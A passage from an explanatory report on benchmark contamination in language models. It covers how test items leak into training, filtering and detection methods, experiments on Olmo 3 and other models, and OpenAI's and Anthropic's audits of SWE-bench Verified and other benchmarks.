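| 1.2 million clean examples | 60.0% | 62.5% | 92.5% | 50.9% | 61.2% |

The GPQA Diamond column is calculated from the averages and the other five scores. The leak added 17 points on GPQA Diamond, more than R1's gain over V3, and none on AMC 2023. The model still failed 60% of the AIME problems with the answers in its training data, evidently because three copies were too few for it to memorize most of them.

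Reinforcement learning is the third route. A leaked question can raise the score even though the model never sees the answer key, because training reinforces answers that match the key. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found such a leak in Olmo 3, an open model with published training data. Its reinforcement learning set contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic-grid puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark, including at least 70% of those with grids of 4×4 or larger. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model and has since fixed the error.

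Those scores rose from 18% to 28.4% before reinforcement learning and to 32.9% after it, when the model still failed about two-thirds of the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues think the final 4.5-point gain probably came from the leak, although the other training questions may have contributed. If the whole gain came from the copied half, the score on that half rose by about 9 points.

Test material can also enter training through answers written by another model. V3's base model was trained on model-written answers by accident, through web pages, while the R1-Distill models were trained on them deliberately. If the model that wrote the answers had learned a test item, it may reproduce the solution when answering a similar question, and the developer of the new model usually can't search the older model's training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research on a related leak, through datasets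 derived from benchmarks that contain no exact copies of the test items.

The last route needs no test text in the training data. A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score is selecting partly for luck. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points too high on average, and the excess will disappear on a new test. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting and warns that leaderboards encourage it. DeepSeek's early use of AIME as a validation set carried the same risk.

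### Filtering by shared words

The standard defence is to delete any training text that shares a sequence of $n$ words with a test item. DeepSeek did this with $n$ set at ten, and the six million mathematics texts it removed were probably not all leaks. For example, the phrase "find the number of ordered pairs of positive integers such that" has eleven words, so if it occurs in one test question, the filter deletes every page that contains it.

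Rewording gets past the filter easily. Take these two versions of the tank question:

- Test item: "A tank holds 240 litres of water and loses 15 litres every hour. After how many hours is the tank empty?"
- Training text: "Water drains from a 240-litre tank at 15 litres per hour. How long until none is left?"

Both versions have the answer 16 hours, but the longest sequence they share is "15 litres". Lowering $n$ to two would catch the second version but would also remove most text on the internet.

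*DeepSeek-R1* describes a second safeguard for post-training, which was to take mathematical fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning prompts only from competitions held before 2023. Because of this date limit, those prompts can't include the AIME 2024 problems, even in reworded form. The limit protects MATH-500 much less, because its problems come from a collection published in 2021. DeepSeek states the limit only for mathematics, so the word filter is the main protection for GPQA Diamond.

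Other developers disclose similar methods. Spiesberger and colleagues list nine model releases, and where the developer gives a sequence length, it is between 10 and 20 words. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning, and it gives no details. The developers of Tülu 3, another open model, drop a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of their test suite, according to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*. A dataset below that threshold could still contain test items, unless the developers use their software's option to delete them individually.

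Stronger filters are practical for small training sets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million pairs, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Pre-training data is far larger, but the compute needed to filter it is a weaker excuse than it seems. Spiesberger and colleagues converted 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, in about two days on eight GPUs. At that rate, a hundred times as much text would take about 38,000 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero and R1.

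### Equivalents in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues used those embeddings to look for soft contamination, their term for training items with the same content as a test item but different wording. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its post-training data. For each test problem, they retrieved the closest texts from each of five datasets, and a language model judged whether each text was equivalent to the problem. A second model checked the positive verdicts.

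They found an equivalent for 75.9% of 468 Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' Python exercises. The Codeforces figure depends heavily on how many matches they checked. The closest match was an equivalent for only 28.4% of the problems, and the other equivalents were further down the top 100. Easier problems had equivalents more often.

Many of these equivalents look quite different from the test item. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a string. A training example asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the problems are the same, and a program for one solves the other. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 matched pairs by type:

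| Relation of the training item to the test item | Codeforces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

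Most people would call the first three rows, which make up 27% of the Codeforces pairs, leaks. The last row, with 63%, is much closer to a contestant practicing on old problems. The second judge's instructions were also loose, requiring only that the training item provide significant insight into a major part of the test problem. A stricter definition would bring the share of affected Codeforces problems below 76%, though the published figures don't show by how much. But the search skipped 99% of the pre-training data, and the first judge missed about 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem included the test problem, so a full search would find more equivalents of every type.

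The team also ran published filters on the pairs it had found. The best single method removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, the combined figure was 0.6%. These rates probably somewhat understate how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data and removed the easy cases. They still show that a second pass with the same kind of filter would remove few of the remaining pairs.

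### Training on half a benchmark

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items of both halves. The training answers came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Besides MBPP and ZebraLogic, they used MuSR, a set of murder mysteries with two suspects each. Each benchmark had a control, a different test from a related field:

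| Benchmark and training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: new stories with the same solution | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MuSR: similar texts that aren't equivalent | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic: no extra training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
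| ZebraLogic: paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic: clues shuffled, categories replaced, text paraphrased | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| ZebraLogic: similar texts that aren't equivalent | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP: no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: alternative Python solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP: similar texts that aren't equivalent | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

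The difference between the halves shows how much of a gain came from training on particular items. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems produced a difference of 14 points, which looks like memorisation. On MuSR the halves barely differed. The model improved by 21 points on mysteries that had not appeared in its training in any form, so it must have learned something about the benchmark as a whole.

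Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the control score stayed flat. But the control, another set of detective stories called TrueDetective, is weak evidence. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, when guessing would give about 24%, and a model that can barely do a test won't show much improvement on it. The choice of teacher also mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on MuSR, and its student reached about 87%. GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker teacher, scores 84.0%, and its student reached about 82%. Olmo seems to have learned its teacher's way of solving such mysteries, which is a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one.

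Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised the score, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered it by almost 9 points. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had already included about half of ZebraLogic, so some of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to it. Training on alternative solutions to MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score, which is hard to describe as contamination. Each MBPP and HumanEval score has a standard error of more than 3 points, so even the direction of the smaller effects is uncertain.

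A second experiment tried to use a realistic dose. In the search, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts to an MBPP problem were equivalents, which comes to 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The team therefore took 10,000 clean fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, the scores on the unseen half were:

| Model | Clean data | With equivalents | Difference |
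|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | +11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | +11.4 |

Four in 10,000 is realistic for one simple exercise, but here 5% of all the training data came from a single benchmark. Ten passes is also a lot, since DeepSeek made two or three when it fine-tuned R1. After five passes, the differences were −0.9, +5.2 and +12.6 points, and part of Olmo's later gain arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. Contamination at this stage of training can therefore inflate scores by 10 points, but that isn't typical.

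### Early leaks that fade and come back

When test items leak into pre-training, the model still goes through later training stages before anyone measures its score. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tracked the effect of such a leak through those stages. They took four small models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and continued their pre-training on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens also contained five copies of the test items from MBPP and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other version was trained only on clean data.

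The contaminated model's score jumped when it trained on the test items, then fell back to the clean model's level over the remaining 23 billion tokens of training, so comparing the two scores at that point would not have revealed the contamination. Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions the same clean post-training, either fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning with GRPO. The gap reopened to more than 2 points in nearly every case and reached 4 points in the smallest model.

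After fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they were also slightly ahead on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which hadn't leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that GRPO helped the models learn more general skills from the leaked items, but they note that the models may have gained simply because those items used the same prompt format as the tests. GSMPlus also isn't fully independent, since its problems are altered versions of those in GSM8K.

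These gaps are small relative to the noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at a score of about 60%, the difference between two models has a standard error of 1.9 points. The published error bars leave out variation between training runs, which could be just as large. The return of the gap is credible because the same pattern appears in two model families and two subjects, but its exact size is uncertain.

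In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to ten copies barely changed the score, but about 100 copies raised it sharply. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. More training on fresh text also reduced the effect of the contamination.

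This is compatible with the experiments in which equivalents helped, because models this small can't do competition mathematics at all. They had no skill for the leaked solutions to build on, so they could score only by reciting. The amount of leaked material was also very large. The test set has 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training data. The same share of V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would be more than 200,000 copies.

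Recitation broke down in long solutions and when the model sampled its tokens more randomly, because a single wrong token can make it depart from the memorised text. R1 writes thousands of tokens with moderately random sampling, so it is unlikely to get through a long solution purely from memory. It could still have memorised a short final answer, such as the number that solves an AIME problem, and reason towards it, but none of these experiments tested that.

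### When practice should count

Much of what the Olmo experiments measured was the effect of practice on the type of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, agree that such practice is not malpractice, just as a student who works through old exam papers isn't cheating. But it distorts comparisons when one model has had more of it than another. Newer models seem to score higher on MMLU than older ones for the same amount of pre-training computation. After the researchers adjusted for practice, newer and older models followed the same curve of score against computation.

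Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same practice before the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied this to reasoning. They first trained each model with reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. The model then trained on the test questions without the answers, earning a reward when its answer matched the most common one among its own samples. Beforehand, models that other groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored on average 27 points higher than it did. Afterwards, their lead almost vanished, although the R1-Distill model stayed ahead.

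Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task. That reading may be too strong, because the second stage is itself a fair amount of reinforcement learning and could have taught the original model something new. Qwen2.5's pre-training data may also have included MATH-500, one of the tests. It is safer to conclude that a short course of practice was enough for the original model to make up the 27 points. Those points still have some value, because someone who downloads the original model gets the low score, not the one it could reach after more training.

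Whether a gain from practice should count depends on the claim. R1's practice on contest problems doesn't undermine the claim that it is better at contest programming, as long as the gain also appears on problems written after the training data ended. To support a claim about programming or reasoning in general, the gain should also appear on a different kind of test that the model didn't practise for. So R1's Codeforces gain counts in full for contests, but its much smaller gain on SWE-bench Verified is the better guide to other programming. A comparison of two training methods requires both models to have had the same practice.

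Spiesberger and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own work. Developers may aim to train on every common task, and a model that has practised everything people ask for is useful even if it generalises shallowly. That is a reasonable goal for a product, but it makes benchmark scores a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar problems, which include most research problems.

### How much inflation to expect in large models

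These experiments don't establish how much to subtract from a frontier model's score. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, while V3 and R1 have 671 billion. In Schaeffer's experiments, larger models gained more from the same number of copies of test material, but developers also train larger models on far more fresh text, which dilutes any leaked material. Nobody has published a controlled test on models the size of V3 and R1, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

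A rough formula is still useful for checking whether a leak could explain a particular gain. If a share $c$ of the test items leaked, the model would score $s$ without the leak, and a leaked item turns a failure into a success with probability $m$, then:

$$\text{inflation} = c\,(1 - s)\,m$$

In the fine-tuning experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, all of GPQA Diamond leaked into the training data, and the score rose from 41.7% to 59.1%, which makes $m$ about 0.3. V3 also scored 59.1% on this test, so if $m$ were the same for a larger model, leaking all 198 questions into R1's post-training would have added 0.409 × 0.3, or 12 points. R1's gain was 12.4. Leaked questions could therefore explain the entire gain only if practically the whole benchmark had passed DeepSeek's filter, or if R1 learned leaked items much more reliably than the small model did. With $m$ at 0.3, 20 leaked questions would have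 added about 1 point, compared with 4 points if R1 had learned every one.

The formula also means that a leak can add little to a score that is already high. A model that would score 94% without the leak can gain at most 6 points, however much of the test it has seen. But two leaked questions can be enough to reverse the order of the leading models on GPQA Diamond.

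## Testing a model for contamination

The inflation formula needs the share of test items that leaked, and outsiders rarely know it. What a tester can find out depends on access to the model and its data:

| Access | Who usually has it | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, or anyone if the data is public | Search for test questions, answers or images |
| Token probabilities | Anyone who can download the model, and some users of commercial models | Check whether test material is unusually probable |
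| Answers only | Any user | Alter the questions or write new ones, and compare scores |

### Searching the training data

Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for benchmark questions in the model's training data. One of the benchmarks was CharXiv Reasoning, which asks about charts from scientific papers. Researchers picked questions with distinctive answers and looked for exact matches in the full pre-training data. Anthropic had filtered out the test images, but most of the question–answer pairs were still in the data.

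A match shows only that the model could have learned the item. Measuring the effect on the score requires another test, and sometimes no good one exists. Anthropic found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on public material such as exams and textbooks, in its training data. It could rewrite only a few of the questions at equal difficulty, so it left the MMMU-Pro score out of the card.

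Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data sometimes search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 MMLU questions. They flagged a question if the search results contained its answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences, and 13.8% met both conditions. They also estimated that contamination added 3 to 5 points to scores, depending on the field. But the size of this effect is an assumption, because the estimate is just the accuracy times the flagged share times a fixed factor of 0.4. For science and mathematics, it is 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4, or 5.4 points.

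### How likelihood tests work

Pre-training and fine-tuning raise the probability of the text in the training data, so a text the model has seen should be unusually probable. The simplest measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$ after reading the tokens before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

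A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, usually the lowest 20%. If $M$ is the set of those tokens, the score is:

$$\text{Min-K\%} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M}\log p_t$$

Any good model can predict most words of an ordinary sentence, so the surprising ones are more informative. In the question about the leaking tank, the surprising tokens are the numbers 240 and 15. Suppose that the text has ten tokens and that the other eight each have a probability of 0.8:

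| Model | Probability of "240" | Probability of "15" | Perplexity | Min-K% (lowest 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen the question | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.54 | −1.26 |
| Has not seen it | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.56 | −3.80 |

A low perplexity alone is weak evidence of contamination, because some texts are easy to predict. Testers therefore compare the model's perplexity on a text with another model's perplexity on the same text, or with its own perplexity on questions it can't have seen. They rate a detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen seen question above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

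These tests are weaker for long reasoning because the tester has the question and the final answer, but not the chain of thought on which the developer trained the model, which is most of the text. Testers usually have the model write its own solution and measure the probability of that instead. But a model's own output is fairly probable under that model whether or not the question was in its training data, and two sampled solutions can differ from the first line onward. Reinforcement learning makes testing harder still, because it rewards any solution that reaches the right answer and doesn't push the model towards one fixed text.

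### Detection before and after reinforcement learning

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* measures how much contamination detection degrades in reasoning models. The researchers split each of six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and AIME, in half. They trained models on one half and checked whether ten detectors could tell it from the other, averaging over eight solutions per question.

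In the first scenario, test questions leak into the fine-tuning that turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model, and reinforcement learning on clean data follows. These are the average AUCs for seven of the detectors, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Detector | What it measures | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Probability of the solution, relative to a second model | 89.1% | 80.1% |
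| Loss | Average log-probability, equivalent to perplexity | 75.5% | 61.3% |
| Min-K% | Least probable tokens | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Max-K% | Most probable tokens | 69.8% | 52.4% |
| CDD | Similarity between repeated solutions | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| Verbatim | Completion of a truncated question | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| Neighbor | Change in probability when the question is reworded | 50.7% | 50.4% |

Three of these detectors barely worked to begin with, and the other four lost between 9 and 17 points. LiRA held up best, but it needs a second model trained on similar data, and someone testing a commercial model is unlikely to have one.

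More than half of the false gain from the leak remained after reinforcement learning, when most detectors performed close to chance. The leak had raised the average score by 8.8 points before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the contaminated model scored 5.0 points higher than a clean model with the same reinforcement learning (45.6% against 40.5%). The study's reported figure is 7.1 points, but that compares the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning.

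The researchers attribute the effect to changes in the model's confidence. After the leak, the model gives its correct solutions to seen questions a higher probability than its correct solutions to unseen ones, and the detectors rely on that gap. Reinforcement learning then raises the model's confidence on both, but confidence has more room to rise on the unseen questions, so the gap narrows. A mathematical analysis under simplifying assumptions traces the effect to how GRPO and related methods weight and limit their updates. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, since the scores stayed inflated and further ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak. A developer can hide a leak this way unintentionally, because reinforcement learning is a normal part of building a reasoning model.

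In the second scenario, a finished reasoning model is fine-tuned on leaked test questions with worked solutions. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gained between 2.7 and 11.8 points on average. LiRA, again the best detector, had average AUCs of 52% to 66%. The study describes this as close to random guessing, which is a little harsh for the 66% on the largest model.

Here the detectors failed because the probability of the models' solutions rose by about as much on the unseen half as on the seen half. The models had apparently learned something that carried over to similar questions, as Olmo 3 did with the murder mysteries. Most detectors assume that contamination means memorising particular items, so they have little to detect when a model learns something more general.

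Results for individual benchmarks are much less certain than these averages. Half an AIME set is only 15 questions, and with 15 seen and 15 unseen questions, a detector that guesses at random will have an AUC below 40% or above 60% about one time in three.

### Questions seen during reinforcement learning

A question can also leak into the reinforcement learning itself, where the model never trains on a written solution. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, looked for a signal that this kind of training does leave. Their starting point is that a model rewarded repeatedly on one question tends to settle on a single way of solving it. The method, called Self-Critique, checks whether the model can still do anything else:

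1. The tester asks the question and has the model write its most probable solution.
2. The tester shows the model that solution and asks for a different one.
3. For every token in both solutions, the tester calculates the entropy, which measures how undecided the model was at that point.
4. The tester compares the two sequences of entropies. If they are very similar, the method flags the question as seen.

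The entropy at token $t$, summed over every possible next token $v$, is:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely. The similarity score also falls when one solution is much longer than the other, since a large change in length suggests a different approach.

To test the method, Tao and colleagues mixed half of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems into a large set of reinforcement learning questions. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle, which can't have been in the pre-training data. The average AUCs over the four tests were:

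| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51% | 53% |
| Min-K% | 49% | 42% |
| CDD | 51% | 50% |
| Recall (change in probability after an unrelated text is put in front) | 59% | 54% |
| Self-Critique | 70% | 64% |

Self-Critique also beat the older detectors on a smaller model trained with three different reinforcement learning algorithms, although its AUC there was only 60% to 61%. It gave almost the same result with the probabilities of only the three most likely tokens at each step as with the full list, so it could work on a commercial model whose developer reveals those three.

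An AUC of 70% is too low to judge whether a model saw an individual question in training. If the scores of seen and unseen questions follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen questions would catch only 18% of seen ones. If 20 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions had leaked, the method would flag about 4 of those and 9 of the other 178.

The method is also weakest on older public benchmarks, where readers would most want to use it. In an experiment with GSM8K, which has leaked widely into pre-training data, the method worked much better on questions that showed less sign of earlier exposure. The largest models tested had 7 billion parameters, so the method's accuracy on a model like R1 is unknown.

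Even a reliable positive result wouldn't show how much contamination had raised the score. In the fragility study, adding test questions to a short run of reinforcement learning had no clear effect on the average score, which went from 40.5% to 39.7% for Qwen and from 35.4% to 37.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Altered questions

Anyone who can query a model can test it for contamination by changing the questions. If the leaking tank holds 360 litres instead of 240, the correct answer changes from 16 hours to 24. A model that still answers 16 is probably reciting a memorised answer. According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a model that reasons should adapt when a question's meaning changes and be unaffected when only the wording does, while a model that relies on memory may do the reverse. Mirzadeh and colleagues applied this idea to a whole benchmark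 in 2024, replacing the fixed questions of GSM8K with many controlled variants, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes.

*Hubble* (2025) supports this experimentally. It trained models on data containing planted test items. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, what the models learned from the planted items did not carry over to minimally changed versions. But the previous experiments found that training on worked solutions can produce gains that do carry over, in which case altered questions won't reveal the leak.

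A drop in the score is also ambiguous. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 MMLU questions, a plain paraphrase and one that described key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Across six models, accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the paraphrases and by 7.0 on the indirect versions. Reddy M and Karmakar take these drops as evidence that the models rely on familiar wording.

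Several details make that reading doubtful. An indirect description adds a step to the question, so it should lower the score even of a model that has never seen the original. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, hardly better than guessing among four options, although DeepSeek reports 90.8% on MMLU. Most likely, the test cut off or misread R1's answers. The averages are also inconsistent. Accuracy on the original questions is 61.5% when averaged over models and 66.0% when averaged over subjects, so the drop on the indirect versions is either 7.0 or 11.5 points.

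As with problems split by date, an older model's scores on the original and altered questions can show how much of a drop comes from difficulty. If a model wrongly gives the original answer to an altered question, memory is a much better explanation than confusion.

Anthropic followed up its search for CharXiv items by changing the question or the image in 100 items so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items. *Section 6*, an online summary of that chapter of the card, gives Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered versions.

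Most of the question–answer pairs were in Anthropic's training data, yet there was no sign that they had raised the score. This is good evidence against a large effect, but a moderate one is harder to exclude. With 100 items in each version, the 1.9-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points. If the altered items were exactly as hard as the originals, a true drop of up to 8 points would still be within the 95% interval. Comparing the results item by item would narrow that range.

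### New questions and missing information

A tester can also write or collect new questions of the same kind instead of altering old ones. R1's result on AIME 2025 is an example. In software engineering, *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports a study by Liang and colleagues in which models such as OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on faults from outside SWE-bench. As with altered questions, the new tasks may simply be harder. Matching them to the old ones by project, length of fix and clarity of description reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

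A third approach is to withhold something the model should need. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on it with search tools. Without tools or a chain of thought, it still scored 24.0%. Some of those answers were long and contained real deduction, so Anthropic also looked at just the answers of up to 5,000 tokens, of which 15.1% were correct. Anthropic considers this figure the better upper limit on memorisation. It may not be a strict limit, since the model could also use a half-remembered answer to decide where to search.

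### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of contamination in a major benchmark. Its tasks come from bugs that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects, and for each one the benchmark includes the fix by the project's programmers. The model gets the bug report and the old code, but not the tests. As in SWE-bench Pro, its fix must pass new tests, and existing functions must still work.

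OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown.

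It selected the 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and a further team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
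| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task of the first kind, the model must make Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails immediately. In a task of the second kind, the original programmers fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

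The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and nobody audited the other 362, so the full share could be higher. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark as flawed. The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, so it isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark.

### Where leaked knowledge helps most

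A model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a score of 95.5% for Mythos 5, so the model must have solved at least 60 of the faulty tasks in an average run. Some of these were probably difficult rather than impossible. On the others, as on SWE-bench Pro, the model may have guessed the missing details or known them from its training data.

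OpenAI found signs of such knowledge in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, which concerns the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 mentioned that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and included it. A model with only the information in the task would have had to guess. But Django's public release notes contain that information, so GPT-5.2 could have learned it without seeing the benchmark.

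Leaked details matter most on faulty tasks whose requirements are unstated, because a model that hasn't seen those details has little chance of solving such tasks. Suppose a model solves 80% of sound tasks without a leak, but only 5% of faulty ones. If a leak turns half of its failures into successes, its score rises by 10 points on the sound tasks and 47.5 points on the faulty ones.

The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. Near the top of this benchmark, knowing unstated details could therefore add about as much to a score as half a year of progress. Leaks didn't necessarily cause the rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

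### Probing three companies' models

To find out how widespread the exposure was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. For each task, GPT-5 had the identifier, description, official fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its instructions, its questions and the opening words of the other model's reply based on what had worked.

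After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then manually reviewed the examples the company published.

All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength:

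- Gemini 3 Flash had only the identifier of a Django task. It reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 had a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database if the username is missing. It gave the exact condition from the official fix, which also covers a missing password. A careful programmer might have added that unprompted.
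- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a comment word for word. But the official fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the public code before anyone fixed the fault. Opus may have memorised Astropy rather than the benchmark.

OpenAI concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation after finding faults in SWE-bench Pro too.

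The probing shows that the models were exposed to benchmark material in training, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks each model recalled. A model that can recite a fix after 15 turns of probing may also not use it when given the task normally, or may be able to solve the task without it.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) showed each model a task's identifier and a few pieces of the description, then had human experts judge what the model could recall. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of leaked solutions, because the 65% figure also counts cases where a model recovered only the files or names involved, which someone familiar with the project could often infer.

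The share of a benchmark that a model recalls can be larger than the gain in its score, because the model might have solved some of those tasks anyway. If a model recalled 18% of the tasks and solved them all, but would have solved 75% of them unaided, recall would add 4.5 points. If the recalled tasks were mostly faulty ones that it would otherwise almost always fail, recall could add more than 15 points.

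### How much of a gain is memory

Anthropic tried to measure how memorisation affected the gain itself. It had a Claude model compare the official fix with every fix written by Claude Mythos Preview and older Claude models, and estimate the probability that each fix was memorised. Anthropic told this judge to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flagged comments copied from the official fix. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic removed the task for all of them and recalculated the scores.

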